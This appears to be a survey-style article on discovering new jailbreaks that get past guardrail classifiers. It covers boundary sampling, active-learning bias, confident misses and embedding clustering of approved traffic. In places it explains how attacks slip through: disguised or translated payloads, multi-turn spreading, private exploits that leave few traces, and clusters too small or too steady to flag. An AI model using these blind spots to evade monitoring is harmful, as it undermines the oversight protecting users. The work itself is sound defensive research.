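# How new attacks on guardrailed language models are found

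## What guardrails do and what counts as a new attack

A guardrail is a classifier, separate from the language model it protects, that blocks or allows prompts or responses. Companies that run chatbots use guardrails to back up safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or its guardrail should prevent. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) points out that new jailbreaks appear all the time and that safety training can lag months behind them because large models take so long to retrain. Engineers can retrain a small classifier much more often, but someone has to notice the new attack first.

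New attacks are hard to notice because reviewers can read only a small fraction of the traffic. Two methods for choosing what they read come up repeatedly in research. Boundary sampling sends reviewers borderline inputs, those whose guardrail scores lie closest to the threshold between allowing and blocking. Embedding clustering converts each conversation that the guardrail allowed into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar conversations lie close together. It then groups neighbouring conversations so that people can review a group at a time. How well either method works depends on where the guardrail makes mistakes and on what counts as new.

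### One request from start to finish

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published an unusually full account of such a system. In the version described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), an input classifier first scores the prompt. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and after every token (a word or piece of a word) an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate exceeds the threshold.

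Each classifier catches some attacks that the other misses. An output classifier that scores the answer alone can miss a harmful answer written in code, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers still obtained answers that looked harmless alone and were harmful only when read with the prompt. The paper's replacement, an exchange classifier, scores the answer together with the prompt.

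Cunningham and colleagues built their production version in two stages to save money. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. Only exchanges that score above the probe's threshold go on to a larger classifier, so an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches it. For the exchanges that do, a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether to block. During a month of shadow running on real traffic, starting in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and passed the rest on its score alone. The full system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

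People choose the classifier's threshold, and the inputs whose score equals it make up the decision boundary. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in a test collection, subject to limits on wrongful refusals. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the guardrails could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate of wrongful refusals. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chatbot. The later system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Thresholds explain only part of that drop, because the team had also expanded the harmless training data and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons.

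### Errors, and why rare attacks make them expensive

A guardrail produces a false negative when it allows an attack and a false positive when it blocks a harmless input. Its true positive rate is the share of attacks it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it allows. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks.

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both the share of attacks it catches and the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, so neither rate means much without the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports very different results for two off-the-shelf detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions an application has given its model. One wrongly flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs, but it caught none of the plainly harmful requests and 8% of the injections hidden in outside material. The other caught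 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs.

A false positive rate of 1% sounds good by comparison. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are attacks, and its guardrail has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

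Only 90 of the 1,089 blocks are correct, about 8.3%. This share is the guardrail's precision. If π is the fraction of traffic that is attacks, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The second term in the denominator keeps precision low, because there is so much harmless traffic that 1% of it far outnumbers the attacks. Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only to 9.1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same rates and shows that cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%. Precision would rise about as much if there were ten times as many attacks.

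Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that watches computer networks for intruders. He assumed that 20 in every million log records came from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He also thought that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

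Recent detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated that a prompt-injection detector with excellent test results had a precision of 0.893 with nine harmless prompts to each attack, but only 0.070 with 999. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) did a similar calculation for detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. At an attack rate of 2%, one of their detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found test sets in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. The share in real traffic is far smaller. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found some kinds of harmful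 content in well under one prompt in a thousand.

When a guardrail blocks automatically, each of those 999 false positives means that someone with an ordinary question gets a refusal. *PromptShield* (2025) examined a detector at a setting where it caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked 3% of harmless use, and doubted that any provider would deploy it. Providers therefore set thresholds to keep wrongful refusals very low, which lets more attacks through. A stricter threshold would have stopped some of the attacks in approved traffic, but others would have passed at almost any threshold.

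### Exploit and payload

Piet and colleagues treat a malicious prompt as an exploit joined to a payload. The exploit is the wording that defeats the safeguard, and the payload is the harmful request. Many jailbreaks that people share online consist of an exploit with a blank where users insert their own payload.

A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with many different payloads. Defenders worry about these most because, as Sharma and colleagues explain, a non-expert carrying out a complicated dangerous process would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions. An exploit that works for only one question would help with a single step, but a universal jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards for the whole subject.

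The distinction between exploit and payload also affects what reviewers should count as a discovery. A known exploit with a new payload may look new to someone who sorts conversations by topic, but the underlying weakness is old. A new exploit is more valuable to find, even if its payload is familiar, because other users can reuse it with different payloads.

Some attacks don't divide neatly into a harmful request and the wording that gets it past the guardrail. Some attackers reword the request until it looks innocent, so the same words both make the request and evade the guardrail. Others spread an attack over many turns of conversation. Piet and colleagues left multi-turn attacks out of their study, along with jailbreaks that work for only a single request, so their definition fits the attacks they collected better than it fits the full range of attacks on guardrails.

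### Variants, drift and out-of-distribution attacks

"New attack" covers at least three situations, and a method that handles one may be useless for another.

A new variant is a known technique that has been paraphrased, translated or given a new payload. Developers can prepare for variants before seeing them. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, expanded their training data with translations, paraphrases and combinations of known jailbreaking techniques.

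Drift is a gradual change in the mix of attacks and ordinary requests across all traffic, so no single conversation is an instance of it. Piet and colleagues describe it in terms of probabilities, where the distribution of prompts and the proportion that are malicious may change from month to month, but the correct label for any given prompt does not. A guardrail's rules can therefore stay correct while its training data becomes outdated, and a detector that they trained once and never updated missed more attacks as the months passed. When ordinary users take up new tasks, a guardrail may also start to block harmless requests of a kind that was rare in its training data.

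An out-of-distribution attack is a kind of attack that the guardrail's training data doesn't include. Piet and colleagues built a separate tool for these attacks because they expected a detector that handles gradual change to do badly if an entirely new technique suddenly appeared.

A novel attack is one that the defender has not seen, while an out-of-distribution attack is one that the guardrail's training data do not cover. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but an attack can be one without being the other. When a safety engineer reads about a new technique on a forum, the attack is no longer novel to her, but it stays out-of-distribution for her guardrail until somebody adds examples and retrains it. A light rewording of a well-known jailbreak may be novel, because nobody on the team has seen it, and still be covered by the training data. The data may even contain techniques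 that nobody on the team has ever read, because developers now use language models to generate training attacks in bulk.

The status of an attack can also change quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) retrained guardrails on a few observed examples of new jailbreaks. This substantially reduced the success of similar attacks and of attacks that the paper classes as out-of-distribution. The results are encouraging for defenders who have already found an example, but they don't show where that example would come from.

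There is no agreed standard for how different a variant must be from known attacks to count as out-of-distribution. An exploit with unfamiliar wording may rely on a familiar trick, and whether it counts as a new kind of attack depends on how narrow the categories are.

### Detection and discovery

In detection, a guardrail computes a score for each input, compares it with the threshold, and blocks or allows the input. Discovery means finding out that the guardrail has been making mistakes. Even a detector with very low error rates may not help its owners with discovery at all, because false positives and false negatives leave very different evidence.

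A false positive is noticeable because the block is logged and the user may complain. A false negative triggers no alert, and the user who caused it has no reason to report it because they got what they wanted. The conversation becomes part of the approved traffic, which is everything the guardrail let through, and looks like the rest of it.

In the worked example, approved traffic holds 98,911 conversations, of which 10 are attacks. Axelsson noted that when attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, and here it is correct 99.99% of the time. This is good for the service as a whole, but it makes the ten attacks very hard to find. Only a person or some other trusted judge can confirm that a conversation was an attack, and every confirmation uses up part of the label budget, the number of conversations that reviewers can judge in a given period. If reviewers judged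 1,000 approved conversations at random, they would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding a missed attack. About one in twelve blocked conversations is an attack, but the guardrail already stops those.

Reading at random is therefore hopeless at this scale. Checking the cases where the guardrail is least certain finds some errors, but it misses those the guardrail makes with high confidence. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call these high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence errors "known unknowns". In their example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may learn to go by colour. If it does, it will label a white dog as a cat with high confidence, because the picture is far from the decision boundary even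 though the training data contained nothing like it.

The guardrail equivalent is a confident miss, an attack that scores as clearly harmless. Text detectors do make confident mistakes in the opposite direction. When Shire and Kim tested one of their detectors on harmless prompts that resembled attacks, 32.1% scored 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and very few scored near the middle. A small change to the threshold would not have corrected those mistakes. Because this result covers only false positives on a deliberately difficult test set, it can't be used to estimate how many missed attacks are confident misses.

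Lakkaraju and colleagues treat discovery as the problem of how best to use a fixed number of questions to an oracle, a source of correct labels. Each question that exposes a confident error earns a point, minus a penalty for asking, and the investigator tries to choose the sequence of questions with the highest total. They tested the idea on images and on the sentiment of texts, but a team with a guardrail and a limited number of labels has much the same problem.

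Piet and colleagues accept that their monitoring may miss a jailbreak the first time someone uses it, but they expect to catch it soon afterwards, because an effective jailbreak spreads and each further use is another chance to find it. This seems right for exploits that people post on public forums. But an attacker who keeps an exploit private might leave only two or three examples in approved traffic, and the reviewers' odds would then be much worse than one in ten.

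## How sampling near the decision boundary works

Boundary sampling tries to beat those odds by using the guardrail's own scores to decide which conversations people read. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called the method uncertainty sampling and used it to sort news stories by subject. For a guardrail, the procedure goes like this:

1. Train a first version on whatever labelled examples exist.
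2. Score a batch of traffic.
3. Select the inputs whose scores lie closest to the threshold, as many as the label budget allows.
4. Have reviewers label them.
5. Retrain on all the labels collected so far, and go back to step 2.

Ideally reviewers would label one input per round, because each new label changes the classifier and therefore which inputs it is uncertain about. Bigger batches require less frequent retraining, but they can fill up with copies of the same text, which could easily happen when a popular jailbreak is circulating. Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from just above the boundary and half from just below. Identical texts get identical scores, so copies of one text could normally take up no more than half the batch.

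### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest measure is distance to the threshold. If s(x) is the guardrail's score for input x and t is the threshold, reviewers get the inputs with the smallest

d(x) = |s(x) − t|

Other measures use the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the possible labels. The margin is the gap between the most probable label, y₁, and the runner-up, y₂:

margin(x) = P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x)

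A small margin means a close call. Entropy takes every label into account and is highest when the probability is spread evenly:

H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x)

A guardrail that only blocks or allows has two labels. If p is the probability that an input is an attack, the margin is |2p − 1|, and both formulas simply measure how close p is to 0.5. Schröder, Niekler and Potthast (2021), in *Revisiting Uncertainty-based Query Strategies for Active Learning with Transformers*, point out that margin and entropy therefore select the same inputs when there are two classes. The choice between them matters only for classifiers that sort content into several categories. Distance to the threshold can give a very different ranking, as it does here for a guardrail that blocks above 0.9:

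| Score | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Distance to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0 |

A committee measures uncertainty in another way. Engineers train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but differ elsewhere, and reviewers get the inputs on which the classifiers disagree. If V(y) of the C members vote for label y, the vote entropy is

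−Σ (V(y)/C) log (V(y)/C)

With five members and logarithms to base 2, a 3–2 split gives 0.97, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a unanimous vote gives 0. Votes ignore how sure each member is. A finer measure, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares each member's probabilities P_c with the committee's mean P̄:

(1/C) Σ_c Σ_y P_c(y | x) log (P_c(y | x) / P̄(y | x))

If every member gives a request a score of 0.5, this measure is zero even though each member's entropy is at its maximum. The request may well be ambiguous, like a chemistry question that either a student or a poisoner might ask, and more training wouldn't necessarily make the scores more decisive. Disagreement between members is a better sign than high entropy that the training data didn't determine how to score a request.

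### When the threshold isn't 0.5

Lewis and Gale selected the headlines with scores closest to 0.5, where their classifier was least sure of the label. They also gave a rule for turning probabilities into decisions, which shows why the operating threshold may lie somewhere else. If correct decisions cost nothing, a false positive costs c_FP and a false negative costs c_FN, a guardrail should block when

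p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

A provider that considers a wrongful refusal nine times as bad as a missed attack should block a prompt only when the probability that it is an attack is above 0.9. The threshold should be 0.1 if the provider considers a missed attack nine times as bad, and 0.5 only if it considers the two errors equally bad. In practice, the threshold could be almost anywhere, because guardrail scores are often poor estimates of probability and providers tend to set thresholds by limiting wrongful refusals.

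When a guardrail's threshold is 0.9, labels on requests that score near 0.9 show what the provider would gain and lose by moving the threshold slightly, while labels on those near 0.5 show where the classifier can't tell attacks from harmless requests. The guardrail allows everything around 0.5, so any attack reviewers find there is one it missed. Boundary sampling strictly means sampling near the threshold, but much of the research samples near 0.5, as Markov and colleagues did in one part of OpenAI's moderation pipeline.

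A team that wants to find missed attacks can sample only from the approved side of the threshold, which avoids labeling attacks the guardrail has already stopped. But the team learns nothing about wrongful refusals, and retraining on a one-sided sample is risky. Most approved inputs near the threshold may be harmless, and a classifier retrained on many harmless examples and few attacks from this region may give the whole region lower scores. Lewis and Gale cited some evidence that training benefits from pairs of examples on opposite sides of a boundary. It would make sense to search for misses on the approved side and still label some blocked inputs for retraining.

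### Why uncertain examples teach a classifier most

Lewis and Gale compare their method to training on misclassified examples. A classifier learns little from another example that it already classifies correctly and confidently, and more from one it gets wrong. Nobody knows which examples it gets wrong until people have labelled them, so the method uses the score to guess. If scores are accurate probabilities and the classifier picks the more probable label, its chance of being wrong at a score of p is the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is 50% at a score of 0.5 and 1% at a score of 0.01. Reviewers should therefore find the most mistakes per label near 0.5.

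In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta describes an ideal case in which inputs lie along a line and a single cut-off separates the two classes perfectly. A learner that labels inputs at random needs about 1/ε labels to reach an error rate of ε. A learner that chooses its inputs can label the one in the middle, work out which half of the line contains the cut-off, and repeat on that half. It needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels, or about 20 where random labelling would take a million.

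Real text is messier, but Lewis and Gale found that uncertainty sampling still greatly reduced the number of labels needed. They chose ten subjects, each making up 0.07% to 0.5% of about 319,000 training headlines from the Associated Press. For each subject they started with three examples and added four uncertain headlines at a time until they had 999 labels. In most cases random sampling needed at least 100,000 labels to do as well, and in some it needed 500 times as many as uncertainty sampling.

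Lewis and Gale also compared the method with relevance sampling, which picks the highest-scoring inputs for labeling. For stories about Burma, uncertainty sampling produced a classifier with an F-score of 0.653, while relevance sampling reached 0.201 with the same number of labels. The F-score combines precision with the share of relevant stories found, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Oddly, training on every headline gave only 0.464. Lewis and Gale suspected that their way of choosing which words to use worked badly on large training sets, which would mean the 500-fold figure overstates their method's advantage.

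The rarity of the subjects matters here because attacks are rare too. Schröder and colleagues found much smaller gains on five text collections, four of which had similar numbers of examples in each class. They adapted BERT, a widely used language model, to each collection and gave it 525 labels in total. Its average accuracy was 0.914 when they selected inputs by margin and 0.899 when they selected at random. Random sampling did well in the early rounds. A selection rule has less room to improve on a random sample that already contains plenty of examples of both classes.

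Nobody in either experiment was trying to fool the classifier; journalists, for example, didn't rewrite their headlines to stay out of the Burma category. Labels near a boundary may also be less reliable than labels elsewhere, since a request that is borderline for a guardrail may be borderline for a reviewer too. Dasgupta notes that mislabelling concentrated near the boundary is a particular problem for this kind of learning, because the region of interest gets noisier as it shrinks.

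### Sampling bias

The main theoretical objection is that the labelled examples stop resembling the traffic. The first few may be a fair random sample, but after that reviewers label only the inputs that the current classifier selects. If the classifier is confident but wrong about some group of inputs, those inputs are never labelled, so there is no evidence to correct the error. Dasgupta calls this sampling bias and considers it the most fundamental difficulty for active learning, in which a classifier helps to select its own training examples.

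His example has four groups of inputs along a line. The classifier can only choose a cut-off and label everything to its right as positive. Taking positive to mean "attack" and negative to mean "harmless", the groups look like this from left to right:

| Group | Share of inputs | True label | Errors with cut-off w | Errors with cut-off w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Harmless | None | None |
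| Second | 5% | Attack | All (5%) | None |
| Third | 5% | Left half harmless, right half attack | None | Left half (2.5%) |
| Fourth | 45% | Attack | None | None |

The best cut-off, w*, lies between the first and second groups and has an error rate of 2.5%. But the two large groups contain 90% of the inputs, so a random initial sample of ten labelled inputs has about a 35% chance of coming entirely from them. All the harmless examples in the sample would then be on the far left and all the attacks on the far right, and the learner would put its first cut-off somewhere in between, inside the third group.

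The input closest to that cut-off also belongs to the third group, so the learner requests its label. The cut-off moves right if the input is harmless and left if it is an attack. Either way, the next query also falls in the third group, and the learner converges on w, the point in the middle of the group where the labels change. It makes no mistakes there, so nothing appears to be wrong. But it classifies the entire second group as harmless without ever requesting a label from it. Its error rate settles at 5%, twice the best possible, however many labels it requests.

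This classifier is very simple, and half of its inputs are attacks, which isn't true of any real chatbot. A modern guardrail could learn a more complicated boundary and classify all four groups correctly if it were trained on examples from each. But more realistic conditions mostly make the problem worse. Dasgupta expects more trouble when inputs have many dimensions, because there are more places where a group like the second one could be missed. A new family of attacks would also make up far less than 5% of traffic, so the initial sample would be even more likely to miss it.

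### Confident misses

For a guardrail, the second group is the attacks it rates as harmless with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute such errors to differences between a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use.

A guardrail with accurate scores can still confidently miss attacks. Suppose all 98,911 approved conversations in the earlier example scored about 0.0001. The scores would predict about ten attacks among them, which is how many there are. The scores would be accurate for the group as a whole, but the guardrail would still be confidently wrong about those ten attacks, and no one could tell them from the other conversations by their scores.

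In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to look for such errors in two classifiers that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or adult content. They estimated that reviewers checking pages at random would have to inspect about 20,000 to find one page of hate speech that the classifier had missed.

The team recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to submit pages that the classifiers would misclassify. At first, workers had to wait for other people to check their submissions, so they couldn't tell how well they were doing. When the team showed them the classifier's decision immediately, many submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because those were easier to find than missed hate speech. The final version of the game gave workers a separate task for each type of error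 and paid up to 50 cents a page, with the highest payments for the errors the classifier had made most confidently.

For comparison, reviewers inspected pages drawn in equal numbers from each band of the classifiers' scores. They found errors in 9% of the pages they checked for hate speech and 16% of those they checked for adult content. The error rates for the workers' submissions were 27% and just over 25%, respectively. More importantly, in a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless, whereas most of the errors in the comparison sample were near the decision boundary.

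The percentages are less impressive than they look, because workers could see the verdict and discard pages before submitting anything, while the reviewers had to judge whatever they got. The comparison sample also wasn't pure boundary sampling. Attenberg and colleagues point out that sampling only low-confidence pages would have produced more errors, but no confident ones. The experiment therefore shows that people can readily find serious errors in places boundary sampling doesn't cover, but not that boundary sampling finds fewer errors overall.

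These errors also had something in common, since new classifiers that the team trained on the pages workers had found could tell the two types of error apart quite well. A classifier trained on the workers' finds did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and one trained on the comparison sample did poorly on the workers' finds, so the two searches had apparently uncovered different weaknesses. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) later combined a crowd with an algorithm that directs the search, and found confident errors more efficiently than the methods they compared it with on three datasets.

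### Variants, drift and out-of-distribution attacks

How much this matters depends on the scores that classifiers give new attacks. The experiments above didn't measure those scores for guardrails, so the argument below is based on how the classifiers work.

Sampling near the decision boundary works best for finding variants of known attacks. A paraphrased jailbreak keeps many of the features that the guardrail learned from the original, so it should lose only part of its score. If the original scored 0.97 against a threshold of 0.8, a variant that gets through might score 0.7, close enough to the threshold for reviewers to see it. Attackers who keep rewording a prompt until it works also usually stop at the first success, which may have only just passed. Bigger changes, such as translation into a language that the guardrail handles badly, could push the score much lower.

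Whether sampling near the threshold catches a drifting family of attacks depends on how fast its scores fall. If the family's typical score falls by 0.1 a month and reviewers read approved inputs within 0.2 of the threshold, they have about two months to catch the family before it falls below that range. If they catch it and the engineers retrain the guardrail, the family's scores should rise again. But if the scores fall from 0.9 to 0.1 between two rounds of labelling, reviewers may never see the family. The band around the threshold also contains ordinary requests. When users take up a new kind of harmless task that the guardrail scores as suspicious, those requests can fill the band and use up the labelling budget.

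A guardrail can give an out-of-distribution attack almost any score. If the payload is in plain words, the guardrail may recognise it and block the attack even though the exploit is unfamiliar. Some attacks will score near the threshold by chance. But if the exploit also disguises the payload, the attack may look nothing like those in the training data, and a guardrail trained on large amounts of harmless text may well score it as confidently harmless. Reviewers who read only samples near the boundary could then work for months without finding it.

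### Can the method be repaired?

One remedy is to add random samples. This works well in Dasgupta's example, where 59 random labels would give a 95% chance of including at least one from the neglected group. It works much less well on approved traffic, where reviewers would have to read about 25,600 conversations for the same chance of seeing at least one of the ten missed attacks in the earlier example. For an exploit that appears only twice, they would have to read about 76,800.

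Random samples are still useful because they give an unbiased estimate of how often the guardrail fails. Lewis and Gale acknowledged that their selected examples couldn't provide one without new statistical methods. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford use weights to correct the bias that selection introduces into the training set. Every input has some chance of selection, and one selected with probability q counts 1/q times in training. An input with a one in 1,000 chance would count as 1,000 inputs if selected, but 999 times out of 1,000 nobody would read it.

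Committees of classifiers address the problem more directly. Dasgupta describes an algorithm that in effect keeps every classifier still compatible with the evidence and requests a label wherever any two of them disagree. In the four-group example, the compatible cut-offs initially include every position between the two large groups. Some lie to the left of the second group and some to the right, so they disagree about it and the algorithm won't overlook it. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved that even a committee of two can reduce error exponentially as the number of queries grows, as long as the queries keep yielding at least a minimum amount of information.

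Guardrails are far from meeting these conditions. Lewis and Gale objected that the theory of committees assumes noise-free data, a perfect classifier and a way of drawing committee members at random from all the classifiers compatible with the labelled data. Dasgupta's algorithm can handle noisy data, but the mathematical bounds it relies on are usually so loose that it requests far too many labels. He also simulated an idealised version that used information nobody would have in practice. It reached the same error rate with 50 labels as random labelling did with about 500, but it had no advantage until it had learned a fairly good classifier.

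A team could instead train five guardrails, but Schröder and colleagues consider such ensembles too computationally demanding for today's deep networks. The bigger concern is that five guardrails with the same training data and similar designs may make the same mistakes. For example, five classifiers that all relied on colour would agree that Lakkaraju's white dog was a cat. An ensemble helps only if some of its members have learned to use different features.

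The remaining proposal is to measure uncertainty by distance from the training data. An ordinary classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from the boundary, even into a region with no training examples. A measure that grew with the distance to the nearest training example would flag such an input whatever score the classifier gave it. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, suggests something similar for unknown unknowns as a direction for future research, with systems that detect anomalous or novel inputs and ask for human help when they need it.

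Sampling prompts far from the training data suits out-of-distribution attacks better than boundary sampling does, but many unfamiliar prompts are harmless. New slang, rare languages and unusual hobbies are also far from the training data, and in a large service they would vastly outnumber new attacks. Conversely, an attack reworded to look like an everyday request could lie very close to harmless training examples. The results also depend heavily on how the system turns text into numbers, because two prompts can share most of their words and have different purposes, or share almost none and use the same trick.

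## How clustering approved traffic works

Clustering doesn't depend on the guardrail being unsure about an attack. Reviewers can find a confident miss this way as easily as a narrow one, as long as enough similar conversations exist to form a group and something leads the reviewers to open it. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Take a sample of approved conversations.
2. Convert each conversation, or a short summary of it, into an embedding.
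3. Group conversations whose embeddings lie close together.
4. Have a language model read a few conversations from each group and write a description.
5. Rank the groups by how suspicious they look.
6. Have people read from the top of the ranking until the label budget runs out.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that follows most of these steps. The sampling rate in the first step affects what reviewers can find. If 200 conversations use the same new exploit, a 10% sample contains about 20 of them and a 1% sample contains about two, probably too few to form a group.

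### What goes into the embedding

The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If engineers scale every embedding to length 1, the squared distance between embeddings a and b is 2 − 2cos(a, b), so ranking pairs of conversations from most to least similar gives the same order as ranking them from closest to farthest apart.

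Embedding the raw text preserves odd wording and formatting, which may be what makes an exploit work. But *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) describes an embedding as a weighted average over a text's tokens, and some models give every token the same weight. With equal weights, a 50-word exploit in a 5,000-word conversation contributes only about 1% of the average.

A summary avoids this problem if it mentions the exploit. Tamkin and colleagues have a model answer a question about each conversation and then embed the answer. They point out that the question affects which conversations are grouped together. Asking about the topic would group chemistry questions with other chemistry questions, while asking about the user's prompting style might group a disguised chemistry question with a disguised question about weapons. The summariser can also miss what a conversation only implies, and an exploit that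 misleads the guardrail and the chatbot might well mislead the summariser too.

### K-means and density-based clustering

For the grouping step, many teams use k-means. An engineer chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm tries to minimise

Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here Cⱼ is the jth cluster and μⱼ is its centre, the average of its embeddings. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It may not reach the lowest possible total, and different starting centres can produce different clusters.

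There is no obviously correct value of k. Adding clusters can always reduce the total, until every conversation has its own cluster and the total is zero. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (2024) tried between one and ten clusters on a collection of red-team prompts and settled on four, because further clusters reduced the total very little. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, call this kind of test subjective and hard to apply. Four clusters would also be far too few to isolate a rare attack. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes use many thousands. They found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though conversations vary continuously and don't fall into well-separated types.

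K-means puts every conversation in a cluster, whether or not it fits, and this is a bigger problem for finding attacks. Suppose 20 attacks share a cluster with 2,000 ordinary conversations, and the average attack is a distance of 1 from the average ordinary conversation. Giving the attacks their own cluster would reduce the total squared distance, which k-means tries to minimize, by about 20. Splitting the ordinary conversations into two halves whose averages are only 0.3 apart would reduce it by 45. If only one more cluster is allowed, splitting the ordinary conversations therefore gives the lower total, and the attacks stay mixed in with half of them.

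HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and can leave conversations out of every cluster. McInnes and Healy recommend it for exploring unfamiliar data because it makes fewer assumptions about what clusters look like. It first computes each conversation's core distance κ, the distance to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour. It then replaces the ordinary distance d between two conversations with

d_mreach(a, b) = max{κ(a), κ(b), d(a, b)}

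Two conversations that are 0.2 apart count as 0.5 apart if one of them has a core distance of 0.5. This moves isolated conversations further from everything else, so a few stray ones are less likely to link two separate groups.

The algorithm next links all conversations within a distance ε of each other and gradually reduces ε, so that one big cluster breaks up into smaller ones. Engineers set a minimum cluster size. When fewer conversations than this split off, the algorithm treats them as dropping out and doesn't count them as a new cluster. Finally, it chooses the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total stability. With λ = 1/ε, the stability of a cluster C is

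σ(C) = Σ_{x ∈ C} (λ_max(x) − λ_min)

where λ_min is the value at which the cluster appears and λ_max(x) the value at which conversation x leaves it. If 100 conversations stay together while ε falls from 0.5 to 0.25, λ rises from 2 to 4 and the cluster's stability is 200. If it then splits into two clusters of 40 that last until λ reaches 5, their combined stability is only 80, so the algorithm keeps the original cluster.

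Anything outside the chosen clusters counts as noise. Twenty very similar attacks can form their own cluster, however many ordinary conversations there are elsewhere. But if the minimum cluster size is 25, those attacks become noise or part of a larger cluster. A minimum of five would avoid this, but it would probably also create many tiny clusters of harmless conversations.

### Which clusters to read first

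A new jailbreak that spreads online should produce a fast-growing cluster. Simple growth rates exaggerate changes in small clusters, where going from two conversations to eight may be chance. If a team samples the same number of conversations each week, it can compare this week's count, n₂, with last week's, n₁, using

z = (n₂ − n₁) / √(n₁ + n₂)

A rise from two to eight gives a score of 1.9, while a rise from 200 to 400 gives 8.2. Even if nothing had changed, about 125 of 5,000 reasonably large clusters would score above 1.96 by chance. Many real increases are harmless, such as a rise in questions about an exam or a new product. An attacker who sends the same number of requests every week produces no growth.

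A second model can also rate how harmful each conversation looks. It can be larger and slower than the guardrail because no user is waiting for its rating. Tamkin and colleagues compared such ratings with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, looking for clusters with high harm ratings that the classifiers rarely flagged. A cluster's average rating can hide a small number of attacks. On a scale from 1 to 5, a cluster with ten attacks rated 5 and 190 harmless conversations rated 1 has an average of 1.2. Ranking clusters by the share of conversations rated 4 or 5 would make those ten attacks easier to notice. Ranking doesn't help if the exploit also fools the second model.

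Teams can also rank clusters by similarity to known attacks, for example by the highest cosine similarity between a cluster's centre and any known attack. This should work well for variants of those attacks. But it has much the same weakness as boundary sampling, because an out-of-distribution attack may resemble no known attack and rank near the bottom. A team that isn't sure which kind of attack to expect could divide its label budget between the three rankings and some randomly chosen clusters.

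### Following clusters from week to week

A team can measure growth rates and drift only if it can match this week's clusters to last week's. The easiest approach is to keep the old centres and assign each new conversation to the nearest one, so that each cluster keeps its identity as its size changes. But a new kind of attack then has to join an existing cluster, where it may show up only as a rise in the average distance to the centre.

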